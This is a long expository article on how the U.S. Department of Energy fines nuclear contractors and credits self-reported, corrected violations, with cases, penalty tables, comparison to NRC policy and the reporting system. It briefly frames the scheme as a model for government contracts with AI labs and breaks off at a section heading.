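# Credit for self-reported violations in nuclear safety enforcement, and its use in contracts with AI labs

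## Why the Department of Energy fines contractors it also insures

The United States Department of Energy owns laboratories, weapons plants and clean-up sites that hold large quantities of nuclear material, and companies and universities do most of the work there under contract. The department can fine a contractor that breaks a nuclear safety rule, but it can reduce the fine, sometimes to nothing, if the contractor found, reported and corrected the violation itself. A government that buys from an AI company has a similar difficulty to the one the nuclear programme has dealt with since 1996, because the company's staff will usually see a dangerous capability or a safety failure before the customer does.

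The Department of Energy's contracts go back to the Manhattan Project. Typically the government reimburses the contractor's costs and may also pay a fee. In *DOE's Nuclear Safety Enforcement Program Should Be Strengthened* (1999), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 34 nuclear sites run for the department in 13 states. With few exceptions no outside regulator licenses or inspects them, so the department regulates its contractors as well as owning the sites and paying for the work. It has also insured the contractors since 1957.

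### The indemnity and the price of renewing it

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because the young nuclear industry was generally thought to need limits on its liability for accidents (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Under the Act, the government promises to cover the department's contractors for their liability to the public in a nuclear accident. This promise, called the Price-Anderson indemnity, extends to subcontractors, suppliers and anyone else who might be legally liable. It covers all of their liability up to a ceiling, and the law caps liability at the same amount, so a contractor should not have to pay victims anything itself.

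Before 1988 the department decided contract by contract whether to indemnify contractors, and did so where it saw a risk of at least $60 million in damage. Congress renewed the Act in 1988, after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and made the indemnity mandatory in every department contract with any risk of a nuclear accident. It also raised the ceiling for accidents in the United States from $500 million to $9.43 billion.

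The contractors have always argued that they could not work without the indemnity. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021) told the department that the potential liability was "simply too great for most contractors" to carry. The contractors have an obvious interest in saying so, but the department, which would have to pay, gave much the same answer. It wrote in its *Report to Congress on the Price-Anderson Act* of March 1999 that competent contractors would be hard to find without the indemnity and that private insurance was probably unavailable for many of its activities. It also noted that it had not yet paid significant sums in claims. Congress has since extended the Act to the end of 2065 and, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024), raised the contractors' cover for accidents abroad from $500 million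 to $2 billion.

A company that will not have to pay for an accident has less reason to prevent one. Congress discussed this problem at length before the 1988 renewal. Some proposals would have withdrawn the indemnity from contractors whose gross negligence or wilful misconduct caused an accident. Opponents objected that good contractors would stay away, and that victims might wait longer for compensation, or get less of it, if the indemnity depended on the contractor's conduct. Congress instead kept the full indemnity, even for grossly negligent contractors, and gave the department the power to fine contractors.

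The fines were part of a bargain, and the law reflects this. Under the U.S. Code, the department may fine only those who have signed an indemnity agreement, along with their subcontractors and suppliers. Congress set the maximum at $100,000 per violation, since raised to $262,614 for inflation, and counted each day of a continuing violation separately. That maximum is tiny next to a $9.43 billion ceiling and could hardly replace the fear of being sued for a nuclear accident. But the department can also fine contractors for conduct that creates no liability, such as skipping an inspection when nobody is hurt as a result.

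### What can draw a fine

The department took five years to turn the new power into a working procedure. It issued the *Procedural Rules for DOE Nuclear Activities* on 17 August 1993, after two rounds of comment. Most of the replies came from contractors or their lawyers. The rules are Part 820 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and Appendix A sets out the penalty policy. The department borrowed part of the approach from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates commercial reactors.

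The contractors' main complaint was that "nuclear safety" could mean almost anything, so they would not know what they could be fined for. The department kept its broad definition but narrowed the grounds for a fine. It can fine a contractor for violating a nuclear safety regulation in the Code, or a compliance order, which is a direct instruction from the Secretary of Energy. It can also fine a contractor for departing from a programme or plan that such a regulation or order explicitly requires, including one the contractor wrote itself. The quality assurance rule, for instance, requires each contractor to write and follow a quality assurance programme, so a contractor that ignores its own programme violates the rule. The department's internal orders, by contrast, bind contractors through their contracts, and breaking one is not in itself a ground for a fine.

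That difference mattered in practice because the department was slow to convert its orders into regulations. It had proposed rules in eleven areas of safety, but GAO found that by 1999 it had finished only two, on radiation protection for workers and on quality assurance. One of the nine unfinished rules would have required contractors to report every occurrence above a set safety threshold. That requirement stayed in the orders. The department later listed nuclear safety management as a third area that its nuclear enforcement staff cover.

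Part 820 requires any information a contractor gives the department to be complete and accurate, and it forbids anyone involved from concealing or destroying information about a violation. Punishing an employee for raising a nuclear safety concern can also count as a violation. These rules do not quite require contractors to report their own faults. Contractors do so voluntarily, through a database called the Noncompliance Tracking System, which they use to report to the enforcement staff.

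The department's *Safety and Security Enforcement Process Overview* (2021) defines a noncompliance as a condition that does not meet one of the department's regulatory requirements. A noncompliance becomes a violation once the department determines that the contractor failed to comply. The department then cites the contractor and states any fine in a Notice of Violation. It first issues a preliminary notice, to which the contractor must reply within 30 days. If the department still finds a violation, it can issue a final notice. The contractor can then accept the fine, ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge or go to court. For lesser matters, the department may publish an enforcement letter, a warning that carries no fine.

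### Who decides

The Office of Enforcement investigates violations and proposes penalties. It is separate from the offices that manage the contracts, which have budgets and schedules to protect and can punish a contractor themselves, chiefly by cutting its fee. Enforcement staff consult the contract managers at every stage but decide for themselves whether to act.

The nuclear weapons sites belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the department. The Office of Enforcement can investigate there and recommend a penalty, but under the current *Procedural Rules for DOE Nuclear Activities* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the NNSA signs the notices and subpoenas. Its Administrator must consider the enforcement director's recommendation but need not follow it, so the head of the agency that needs the weapons work done also decides whether to fine the company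 doing it.

In November 2025 the Department of Energy (2025) placed the Office of Enterprise Assessments, the parent of the Office of Enforcement, under the Office of Management. *The DOE reorganization's impact on nuclear*, published by the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, listed Enterprise Assessments among the cuts. This was true of the top-level chart but could mislead, because a chart that the Department of Energy (2026) issued in March 2026 still includes the Office of Enforcement, with a nuclear safety branch and an acting director.

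### The contractors that did not have to pay

For years the department did not collect a good part of the fines. The 1988 law exempted seven institutions by name for their work at particular laboratories. They included the University of California for Los Alamos, Livermore and Berkeley, the University of Chicago for Argonne, and AT&T for Sandia. The inclusion of AT&T, a telephone company, suggests that the exemption did not depend on nonprofit status. GAO explains that the laboratory contractors of the time earned no fee beyond their costs. A fine would have come out of a university's own assets, and Congress feared that the universities would give up the laboratories rather than pay. In 1993 the department went further and promised to cancel any fine against a nonprofit educational institution.

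The safety rules still applied to all of them, so the department would investigate, work out a fine and then waive it. At Livermore in July 1997, five workers took in radioactive material while shredding a contaminated air filter, and one received a dose above the legal limits. The area's only air monitor with an alarm was switched off. Eight months earlier, the laboratory had itself reported that workers were not following its safety procedures, but it had not fixed the problem. The department set the fine at $159,375 and collected none of it. Its *1998 Annual Report Price-Anderson Nuclear Safety Enforcement Program* (1999) shows that it waived $425,625 of the $1,235,000 in penalties for 1998, a little over a third. GAO found that the department had waived about the same share since 1996.

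The list also became outdated as laboratories changed operators. Lockheed Martin took over Sandia and became liable to fines. Brookhaven passed to a nonprofit company that was also liable, because it was neither on the list nor an educational institution, although the nonprofit operators of other laboratories were exempt.

In its 1999 report to Congress, the department proposed exempting every nonprofit from fines. It argued that universities would not put their endowments at risk, and that it would have to pay them higher fees to compensate for the risk of a fine. Those higher fees would take money from research without creating a real incentive for safety. The department preferred to use the contract, by cutting fees or, in the worst case, ending the agreement. But the argument about fees also applies to profit-making contractors, which can raise their prices to allow for fines, and the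 department was willing to keep fining them. GAO disagreed with the department, arguing that nonprofits by then earned fees from which they could pay fines and that the contract tools had not been enough to solve the safety problems. It suggested that Congress consider ending the exemption.

In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress made nonprofit contractors subject to the same fines as other contractors, but protected their endowments by capping the total each one pays at the fees it receives in a year. The department's regulation takes this to be the fiscal year of the violation. The cap applies only if none of the contractor's net earnings go to a private individual or a for-profit company, so a laboratory operator that shares its profits with a commercial partner would not qualify.

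The change applied only to contracts entered into on or after 8 August 2005, so the old exemption continued for earlier ones. In January 2008 the department was still waiving fines under a contract from 2003. When it amended *Procedural Rules for DOE Nuclear Activities* (2009), it decided that a contract renewed through an option in its original terms kept its original date, while an extension negotiated without competition counted as a new contract. The exemption for older contracts was still in the regulation in July 2026.

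### The contractor knows first

Even a fine that every contractor must pay does little if the department never learns of the violation. In 1999 its field offices counted about 2,000 facilities under the radiation protection rule alone. The department has always taken few enforcement actions by comparison. In 1998 it reviewed 915 noncompliances and took 13 enforcement actions. The parent office's *Fiscal Year 2025 Year-End Report* (2025) lists 18 enforcement outcomes across nuclear safety, worker safety and information security. Only two concerned nuclear safety, and both were enforcement letters. The report also mentions "significantly reduced federal staffing".

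The programme therefore depends on what contractors choose to report. The department says that contractors are in the best position to identify, report and correct noncompliant conditions, and that those who do so will escape enforcement unless the actual or potential consequences are significant. An accident that reveals a violation is a self-disclosing event, and the contractor usually gets no credit for finding the violation. But the department may never learn of a missed test or a wrong log entry unless the contractor reports it.

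If the department charged the full fine for every violation a contractor admitted, a contractor that reported would certainly pay, while one that kept quiet would pay only if the department found out (the detection probability). Reporting also has a cost of disclosure, which is any cost besides the fine, such as that of an investigation, a delay or a lost fee. Financially, keeping quiet would almost always be the better choice. To change this, the department reduces fines for contractors that report, which it calls mitigation. It starts with a base penalty that depends on the severity of the violation, then takes off up to half for finding and reporting the violation and up to another half for correcting it.

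A case from a small test reactor in Idaho involved both kinds of conduct. In October 1997 Lockheed Martin's Idaho company discovered that someone had disconnected a wire in the system that shuts the reactor down in an earthquake. It reported the fault and, while investigating, found that operators had signed for safety checks that two people had to perform together, on days when one of the two was not in the building. The reactor manager had already noticed this and had spoken to the operators about the proper method, but he had not passed the matter on. An outside inspector would probably not have found it. The department set a starting fine of $55,000 for each violation, then cancelled the fine for the wire and charged the full amount for the records.

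## How the penalty for a self-reported violation is calculated

The department first assigns each violation a severity level, which sets the base penalty. Both of the Idaho violations started at $55,000 because they were given the same level. The department then adjusts the base penalty, checks the result against the legal maximum and, in the worst cases, charges for more than one day of the violation.

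These steps come from Appendix A to Part 820 in the Code of Federal Regulations. The Department of Energy's 2021 process overview explains how enforcement staff apply them. The steps leave a great deal to judgment. The department treats Appendix A as general guidance, not as a regulation, and warns contractors that it "may well deviate" from the appendix.

### Severity and the base penalty

A Severity Level I violation harms the safety of workers or the public, or has a high potential to do so. Level II covers significant carelessness that could lead to harm if uncorrected, and Level III covers lapses that are less serious but more than minor. The base penalty is 100 percent of the legal maximum at Level I, 50 percent at Level II and 10 percent at Level III.

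The Department of Energy's *Civil Penalty Tables* lists amounts of $262,000, $131,000 and $26,200 from 27 December 2024. The Office of Enforcement gets the first figure by rounding the maximum of $262,614 down to the nearest thousand. The amounts normally rise every year with inflation, but they did not in 2026. The law ties the increase to the consumer price index for the previous October, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not produce because of a government shutdown. Vought (2026), the director of the Office of Management and Budget, told agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to keep using the 2025 amounts.

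The department can raise a violation to a higher level based on how long it lasted, how often it happened, whether the contractor had been warned and how the contractor had performed in the same area before. It treats deception as more serious than negligence, and a senior manager's involvement as more serious than a foreman's. A contractor gets no reduction when its managers were not involved, because the department reasons that a reduction could encourage managers to stay out of safety work.

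At Level III the department usually proposes a fine only if the contractor failed to correct a similar violation earlier. Isolated minor violations do not lead to a notice, but the contractor must still track and correct them.

The department also decides how many violations to cite, and this can matter more than any credit. At today's rates, four related Level II violations would cost $524,000 if cited separately, $131,000 if grouped as a single Level II problem, or $262,000 if grouped and raised a level. According to the Department of Energy, enforcement staff group violations to lower the fine when a contractor has been unusually aggressive in finding and correcting them, or had already started improvements that had not yet taken full effect. They cite violations separately when, for example, the department had to step in before the contractor would acknowledge a problem. A contractor's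 candour can therefore save it money before the department applies any percentage credit, but the contractor cannot predict how much.

### Credit for finding and reporting

To decide how much of the 50 percent for finding and reporting to allow, the department considers how easy the violation was to find, whether the contractor's own checks found it, and how complete the report was. A contractor gets none of the 50 percent if it reports late or fails to take the immediate steps needed to restore compliance or make the facility safe. It normally gets none if it reported only after significant pressure from the department.

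Appendix A is not quite consistent about violations that the contractor could have found sooner. In one paragraph, the department says it will normally reduce the fine for anything a contractor finds through its own monitoring, "regardless of whether prior opportunities existed". In the next, it says it will consider the number and age of those opportunities. The department may intend missed opportunities to affect only the size of the reduction. Either way, a contractor that finds an old fault cannot count on the full 50 percent reduction, which weakens the incentive to report the faults that everybody else has missed.

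To get credit for reporting, a contractor usually has to enter the noncompliance in the Noncompliance Tracking System. For matters below that system's reporting thresholds, an entry in the contractor's own tracking system is enough if the department has access to it and the entry identifies the matter as a noncompliance. The contractor loses the credit if the department later finds that the entry significantly misdescribed the facts and their importance to safety.

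### When an accident reveals the violation

A contractor usually loses this credit after a self-disclosing event, even if it reported the violation. The credit depends on whether the contractor could reasonably have detected any of the noncompliances that contributed to the event. Warnings from equipment vendors, routine tests, drifting instrument readings and remarks by workers count as chances to detect them.

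In an example in Appendix A, a worker takes in radioactive contamination after using protective clothing improperly, because the permit that set out the precautions for the job was unclear. The contractor could have found the fault in the permit through an independent review, or by encouraging its workers to ask questions, so it gets no credit for identifying it after the accident. If the procedures had been adequate, the staff had generally followed them and a single lapse had led to the accident, the department might reduce the penalty, because nobody could reasonably have expected the contractor to find the lapse beforehand.

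Without this rule, a contractor could neglect its own inspections, wait for accidents and collect the discount by reporting what the Department of Energy was about to learn anyway. But the rule also gives a contractor less to gain from being open about causes once an accident has happened. The department partly offsets this by generally giving credit for noncompliances that a contractor finds on its own initiative while investigating the broader implications of a problem.

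The Department of Energy expects contractors to notice trends like the one at the High Flux Isotope Reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where tests from 1995 to mid-1997 showed that the electrical resistance of the emergency cooling pump motors was deteriorating. Nobody corrected the problem, and several motors failed at once during a test in July 1997. The department cited this and two other sets of violations at Level II. It reduced the total penalty by only 25 percent, from $165,000 to $123,750, to credit the contractor's broad investigation and site-wide action.

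### Credit or a surcharge for correction

The base penalty can fall or rise by up to 50 percent depending on the contractor's corrective action. To earn the reduction, the contractor has to do more than fix the immediate fault. It should also find the underlying cause, look for the same problem elsewhere, take steps to stop it recurring and later check that those steps worked.

Enforcement staff use a guideline that a contractor should normally investigate a noncompliance, analyse its causes and develop corrective actions within 45 calendar days of identifying it. Carrying out those actions can take longer, and the Department of Energy accepts that a significant event with broad deficiencies may take more than 45 days to analyse.

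A contractor does not normally get the full reduction if the department had to press it to broaden its corrective action, or if it ignored an earlier warning. It typically gets none if it broke the rules on quality improvement, since those rules already required it to find and correct problems. Enforcement staff often have to decide before anyone can tell whether a correction has worked, and in those cases they give credit partly for a convincing plan.

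### Four outcomes at current rates

The table applies these rules to one violation. The first three rows charge for a single day and the last for ten.

| What happened | Finding and reporting | Correction | Level I fine | Level II fine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The contractor found, reported and thoroughly corrected the violation | −50% | −50% | $0 | $0 |
| An accident revealed the violation, and the contractor thoroughly corrected it | 0 | −50% | $131,000 | $65,500 |
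| The contractor found and reported the violation but corrected it poorly | −50% | +50% | $262,000 | $131,000 |
| Managers knew of the violation and stayed silent for ten days | 0 | 0 | $2,620,000 | $1,310,000 |

Correcting a violation poorly can cancel the whole benefit of reporting it, as the third row shows. If an accident had revealed the violation and the contractor had then corrected it poorly, the Level II fine would rise to $196,500. The same surcharge would raise a Level I fine to $393,000, but the fine for one violation on one day cannot exceed $262,614. The surcharge can therefore add almost nothing to the fine for a Level I violation that an accident reveals, unless the department also charges for extra days.

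The Department of Energy can charge a contractor for more than one day of a violation if the contractor knew or should have known about it and had the chance to report and correct it but did not. For most violations, the department starts from the single-day amount. It considers charging for more days when the most significant problems have persisted or recurred, for example when managers knew of a violation and chose not to report it. The department decides whether to charge for extra days and how many, so a Level I violation that went unreported for ten days could bring a penalty of anywhere from $262,000 to $2.62 million. Whether that is enough to make managers report also depends on how likely the violation is to be detected.

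The department can also reduce a fine for reasons unrelated to reporting. It can lower or cancel a fine if its own staff gave the instruction that caused the violation, provided someone wrote the instruction down at the time. It can also reduce a fine for a company with 250 or fewer workers, or for one that can prove the fine might bankrupt it. A shortage of funds for safety work does not excuse a violation. A contractor that cannot afford to comply must ask for an exemption or work with the department to change or stop the activity.

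### When the department takes no action

Most reported noncompliances never reach this arithmetic. The Department of Energy generally decides against an enforcement proceeding if all seven of these conditions hold:

1. The contractor found the noncompliance before an event disclosed it, and promptly reported it or entered it in its own tracking system, depending on the threshold.
2. The violation was not wilful.
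3. It did not repeat an earlier violation whose correction should have prevented it.
4. The contractor promptly began to correct the condition.
5. It took, or committed itself to, comprehensive corrective action.
6. It has shown that it has effective and transparent processes for finding, describing, correcting and reporting noncompliances.
7. The noncompliance was neither serious nor potentially serious.

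The sixth condition makes a contractor's record matter as well as its conduct in the case at hand. Under the seventh, a contractor that reports a serious violation cannot expect to avoid a proceeding altogether, but it can still avoid the fine. The department's conditions for waiving only the fine, listed in the Code of Federal Regulations, are fewer and do not include the seriousness of the violation. If the department waives the fine, the contractor still receives a public Notice of Violation.

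If a contractor correcting a Level II or III violation finds more violations with the same root cause, the department may decide not to bring a second enforcement action. Without that possibility, a contractor might not look beyond the fault the department already knew about.

A contractor can also ask the Department of Energy to settle through a consent order, in which it need not admit a violation. The department works out what the fine would have been and may reduce it further for an early settlement. It expects the contractor to have a history of finding and reporting problems before accidents reveal them, not just a recent effort to do so. The department made its first such agreement under the nuclear safety programme in 1998 with Kaiser-Hill, its contractor at the Rocky Flats plant. Kaiser-Hill paid $100,000 after several workers received small, unplanned exposures to radiation. The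 department settled because the company had a good record of finding and correcting problems and had responded quickly to these exposures.

### Why one Idaho fine disappeared and the other did not

The Department of Energy's *Preliminary Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty of $55,000* (1998) covers both Idaho violations, so the same official applied the same policy to both on the same day.

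Someone probably disconnected a wire in the earthquake shutdown system after a test on 22 October 1997. Operators ran the reactor three times before 31 October, when one of the company's evaluators asked to see the equipment. An earthquake in those nine days was unlikely, but the company could not show that it had run the reactor within its safety limits, and the department rated the violation Level II. The company received full credit for promptly investigating and reporting the violation and taking comprehensive corrective action, even though operators could have noticed the fault during any of the three runs.

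The company's evaluator also uncovered the false records, so who found the violation does not explain the difference. The records covered three safety checks on 23 and 24 October. The reactor manager, who knew about two of them, should have filed deficiency reports under the company's procedure. The company filed them only in January and February 1998 and did not promptly report the matter to the department.

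The manager and the two operators also failed to tell the company's investigators the whole truth, so the company wrongly concluded that the operators had carried out the checks together on 27 October. The Department of Energy's investigators found that nobody had ever done them correctly. The manager had suspected this but admitted it only after the department began its own investigation. In its annual report, the department explained that it gave no reduction because there had been earlier opportunities to disclose the problem and a supervisor was involved in the failure to do so.

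The department in effect treated the manager's knowledge as the company's. This was hard on any senior officials whose own staff had misled them, but the opposite rule would reward a company for keeping bad news from its senior officials. The fine was mild. The department could have added up to $27,500 for poor correction and could have considered charging for more than one day, but it did neither. The company paid the ordinary base penalty for a Level II violation, so the concealment raised its fine only by the discount it lost.

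### Fines and cuts in the contractor's fee

The Department of Energy can respond to a nuclear safety violation with both a fine and a cut in the contractor's fee. Under Appendix A, it considers the two separately, and a decision about the fee is not supposed to affect the fine. In practice, though, the department says its enforcement staff will consider reducing or dropping the fine when a fee cut is of similar size and clearly relates to the same violations.

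Worker safety has a stricter rule, under which the department may fine a contractor or cut its fee for a violation, but not both. The official who manages the contract must consult the Office of Enforcement before cutting the fee, and the Notice of Violation will state whether a fee cut has replaced the fine. The maximum fine is also lower, at $121,876 per violation per day.

Fee cuts can match or exceed fines. The department cut one contractor's fee by $160,000 in Nevada and another's by $402,570 at Paducah, Kentucky. The Paducah cut was about one and a half times the maximum fine for a nuclear safety violation lasting one day.

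The reporting credit applies to the fine, but Appendix A does not require the contract's managers to reduce a fee cut in the same way. A contractor that reports a nuclear safety violation and corrects it perfectly could therefore have its fine cancelled and still lose part of its fee.

### How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does it

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also gives separate credits for finding a violation and for correcting it, but it awards each one in full or not at all. Its revised enforcement policy took effect on 27 February 2026 (NRC, 2026). The revision clarified how both credits work, according to Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025), and kept them separate. In *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy*, Wright voted as the commission's chairman for a draft under which a company normally pays nothing if it earns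 both credits, the base penalty if it earns one, and twice the base penalty if it earns neither.

Under the NRC's policy, a company that thoroughly corrects a violation after an accident would usually pay the full base penalty, whereas the Department of Energy could charge half. The NRC makes an exception and considers only the correction if the violation is not wilful, is at Level III (the second least serious of its four levels), and the company has had no significant enforcement action in the past two years or since the inspection before last, whichever period is longer.

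The NRC is more generous about who found the problem. It normally gives credit for a problem the company found before an event, even if the company had missed earlier chances to find it. It can also give credit when its own inspector found the violation, if the company could not reasonably have found it sooner. After an event, it normally gives credit if the event happened during a test or other check the company was running to look for problems.

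These credits matter less at commercial power reactors than elsewhere because the NRC assesses most violations there through a separate system of colour-coded inspection findings. Under that system, it considers a fine only when a violation had actual consequences. The NRC's legal maximum fine is $372,240 per violation per day, which is higher than the department's. The NRC's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) left that figure unchanged.

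The NRC can treat the least serious violations as "noncited violations". Its inspectors record the violation briefly, and the company need not send a written response. If the NRC has approved the company's corrective action programme, a violation can qualify even if an inspector found it, but the company must enter it in the programme and restore compliance within a reasonable time. Without an approved programme, the company must have found the violation itself. The Department of Energy can similarly close a minor report with a note in the Noncompliance Tracking System once it has confirmed the correction.

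Wilful violations do not normally qualify as noncited, but Wright approved a narrow exception. The company must have found the violation, promptly told the NRC, and taken significant remedial action. The person responsible must have held a low-level position and acted without management's involvement. The reactor manager's conduct alone would have disqualified the false records in Idaho.

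## How contractors report through the Noncompliance Tracking System

Pipefitters at Hanford, a nuclear clean-up site in Washington State, noticed faulty welds in pipe they were about to install for moving nuclear waste underground. Their employer, Fluor Federal Services, had inspected and accepted the pipe on delivery. Fluor and CH2M Hill, the contractor that managed the waste tanks, both investigated and found problems in their own quality assurance programmes. They settled with the Department of Energy in July 2000. According to the department's *2000 Annual Report*, Fluor paid $100,000 and CH2M Hill $50,000, and the department settled because both companies had investigated promptly and corrected the problems thoroughly.

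A contractor that found such a pipe today would have to decide whether the bad welds broke a nuclear safety rule and, if so, whether to report them through the Noncompliance Tracking System (NTS) or only record them in its own tracking system.

### How a contractor screens a problem

The Department of Energy's *Safety and Security Enforcement Coordinator Handbook* (2021) lists many sources from which contractors learn of problems, including their own audits, outside inspections, operations logs, radiation and injury reports, employees' concerns and subcontractors' records. Much of this information has nothing to do with nuclear safety. In fiscal 2023, contractors' employee concerns programmes, which take complaints from staff, opened 1,514 files on matters ranging from harassment to safety, according to slides from the department's *2024 DOE Safety and Security Enforcement Workshop* (2024).

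An employee called the enforcement coordinator usually runs the screening. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, trained officers across the site screen the issues in the lab's tracking system, and the lab compiles the results every quarter to look for trends.

If a problem breaches a regulation, the contractor records it as a noncompliance and also reports it to the NTS if it meets one of the department's thresholds. The contractor handles other problems through its ordinary local process. Noncompliances below the thresholds stay in the contractor's own system, where the contractor should note how it found each one and which rule was involved, and keep the entries searchable for the department's staff. The Office of Enforcement can still act on such an entry if the contractor does not correct the problem or should have reported it to the NTS.

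The right place to report the Hanford pipe would have depended on how thoroughly the contractor investigated. A bad weld that a fitter caught in time might have stayed in the contractor's own system. Once the contractor found that its purchasing and inspection had failed, it had a wider management problem, which belongs in the NTS even if no accident has happened. A contractor that investigates less thoroughly will therefore have less to report.

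### The reporting thresholds

Most of the nuclear safety thresholds come from the department's occurrence reporting order, which requires contractors to report accidents and other unwanted events. The table summarises the main thresholds.

| Kind of event | What meets the threshold |
|---|---|
| Emergencies and near misses | An operational emergency, a near miss or a formal shutdown for safety reasons |
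| Fires and explosions | Any fire in a nuclear facility, or an unplanned explosion that disrupts normal operations |
| Safety limits | A breach of a technical safety requirement or of a hazard control in the facility's safety analysis, or more radioactive material than the facility's hazard category allows |
| Accidental chain reactions | An actual chain reaction, the loss of a control against one, or the absence of any documented control |
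| Safety equipment | A fault that stops the most important safety equipment from doing its job when it should be available, or an event that sets such equipment off |
| Radiation and contamination | A dose above the department's limits, an unmonitored exposure, a release to the environment, or contamination off the site at more than 100 times a set value |
| Nuclear explosives | Damage to the explosive, a compromised safety feature or a violation of a safety rule |

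The contractor reports an event on the list to the NTS only if it also finds a noncompliance with a nuclear safety rule. It should also consider reporting a noncompliance that could cause radiological harm, even if the event is not on the list.

Four other conditions are reportable whether or not there has been an event:

- **Programmatic problems.** These are weaknesses in management or its controls that need broad correction. Workers in several divisions ignoring the limits in their radiation work permits would be an example.
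- **Repetitive problems.** These are two or more similar noncompliances, where correcting the earlier one should have prevented the later one.
- **Wilful noncompliance or misrepresentation.** A false record is reportable however unimportant the work it describes, so the Idaho reactor's false records would meet this threshold even if the safety checks had been trivial.
- **Retaliation.** A contractor should report that its management punished a worker for raising a nuclear safety concern once an authoritative body, such as its own employee concerns programme or the department's Inspector General, first reaches that conclusion.

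In a retaliation case, a contractor that waits for the result of an appeal loses the credit for timely reporting. It can instead report the decision and add that it intends to appeal.

Retaliation matters to the whole system because workers are one of its main sources of information. In January 2015, Savannah River Nuclear Solutions fired the manager of its employee concerns programme, who had given information to GAO auditors a few months earlier. The Inspector General found in January 2017 that this disclosure had contributed to the dismissal. The Department of Energy proposed a fine of $320,000 under the worker safety rule, which has the same reporting threshold for retaliation. It gave no reduction and charged for extra days, and the company paid.

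The Department of Energy's *Identifying, Reporting, and Tracking Nuclear Safety Noncompliances Under Price-Anderson Amendments Act* (1998) says that contractors should not withhold a report because they think the matter is unimportant or doubt that the Office of Enforcement would investigate it. It also replaced the term "minor noncompliance" with "noncompliance below an NTS reporting threshold". This removes one excuse for contractors, who have an interest in calling their own faults minor. But they still have to judge whether a weakness is broad enough to be programmatic, or whether two incidents are similar enough to be repetitive, and an outsider would find programmatic and repetitive problems the hardest to see.

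The Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2025) replaced the general occurrence reporting order at that office's facilities in August 2025. In 2026, the department was still posting the August 2021 handbook, whose reporting thresholds refer to the general order. Contractors at those facilities presumably have to match the old categories to the new ones themselves.

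### Filing, correcting and closing a report

A contractor should normally file within 20 calendar days of determining that a noncompliance exists. Because the contractor makes that determination itself, slow screening can delay the deadline. The department's main safeguard is to count a slow response against the contractor when deciding whether to investigate.

The Department of Energy does not expect a contractor to complete a full investigation before filing a report, and the contractor updates the report as it learns more. The department does not propose a penalty based solely on the initial description. The report should summarise what happened and identify every noncompliance involved, including those that did not cause the event. It should also state the main corrective actions, and a promise to analyse the causes and draw up a plan is not enough. Less serious problems do not need a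 full root cause analysis.

When the contractor finishes the corrective actions, it marks the report as completed. The department's field office, which oversees the site, then checks whether the contractor did the work effectively and either recommends closing the report or asks for more action. The Office of Enforcement closes the report if it has no concerns of its own.

The case of Kaiser-Hill, the contractor at Rocky Flats, shows why someone other than the contractor should check that promised corrections are made. The department fined the company $82,500 in August 1999 after it bought 69 defective nuclear waste containers. The department held off from acting on similar violations on the condition that Kaiser-Hill corrected its purchasing. A later review found that the company had bought protective clothing that was splitting at the seams, and in January 2000 the department fined it another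 $55,000 for failing to carry out the promised corrections.

### Why some reports are voluntary and others mandatory

Reporting a nuclear safety noncompliance to the NTS is voluntary, but contractors must report many of the underlying events through a separate database, the Occurrence Reporting and Processing System. A fire in a nuclear facility might need both reports, or only the occurrence report if nobody broke a rule. A contractor that discovers a falsified record should file in the NTS even if it has no accident to report.

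At the Department of Energy's *2024 DOE Safety and Security New Enforcement Coordinator Workshop* (2024), officials explained that an occurrence report is not a substitute for an NTS report because the NTS deals with compliance rather than events. A contractor can accurately describe a fire in an occurrence report without acknowledging that its staff ignored the fire rules, but in the NTS it has to identify the rule and explain how it will return to compliance.

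The officials also said that voluntary reporting supports the department's policy of rewarding contractors that find their own faults. There is a reasonable case for this, since a duty to report applies only to what a contractor knows. That duty gives the contractor little reason to look for more faults and might even discourage it from looking, while credit for finding them gives it a reason to look. But reporting is "voluntary" only in the sense that a contractor does not break the rules merely by failing to file. It can still lose the reporting credit if it doesn't file.

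Contractors report security incidents differently. They must use the Safeguards and Security Information Management System, a classified database, to report Category A incidents, which include the loss, theft, compromise or suspected compromise of classified material. In 2024 they had at most five calendar days to make a preliminary inquiry, categorise the incident and notify the department. Category B covers breaches of procedure in which a compromise did not happen or was very unlikely. Contractors can record these locally but need documented evidence that the lower category is right.

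Category A reports are probably mandatory because the government may need to act quickly to limit the damage from a leak, and it cannot wait for a contractor to decide whether a smaller fine is worth the trouble of reporting. Occurrence reports are mandatory for the same reason, since a serious nuclear accident may also require a quick response. However, contractors can choose whether to report that a nuclear safety rule was broken, or that they found a fault that has not yet caused an event.

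### What the Office of Enforcement does with a report

The Office of Enforcement assigns each NTS report to an enforcement officer, who assesses whether the contractor may have violated a requirement and how serious the matter is. The officer often talks to the field office and the contractor, and can ask for documents such as the contractor's analysis of causes. The officer usually finds that the significance is low, and the office then only tracks the report until it closes.

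If the matter needs more attention, the office can make a short fact-finding visit, publish an enforcement letter or open a formal investigation. It can also send the Department of Energy's field managers an advisory note about a contractor's performance. The department usually opens an investigation promptly after a death, a radiation dose above the legal limit, a wilful noncompliance that put safety at risk or a confirmed case of retaliation.

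Officers also look outside the NTS for noncompliances, in occurrence reports, inspection findings and news coverage. Anyone can ask them to investigate a nuclear safety matter, anonymously if they wish. The department's field staff should tell them about any noncompliance that seems to meet the thresholds but that the contractor declined to report. A contractor that files an occurrence report but nothing in the NTS takes a considerable risk, because an officer may still find the noncompliance.

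The office aims to decide within 60 days of the discovery of an event or condition whether to investigate it. It then allows 150 days for the investigation and another 150 for the outcome, about a year in all. These are only guidelines. Two workers were involved in unauthorised access to a high radiation area at Lawrence Livermore on 11 July 2025, and the Department of Energy's *Notice of Intent to Investigate, Lawrence Livermore National Security* (2025) followed 160 days later, on 18 December.

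### Program assistance reviews

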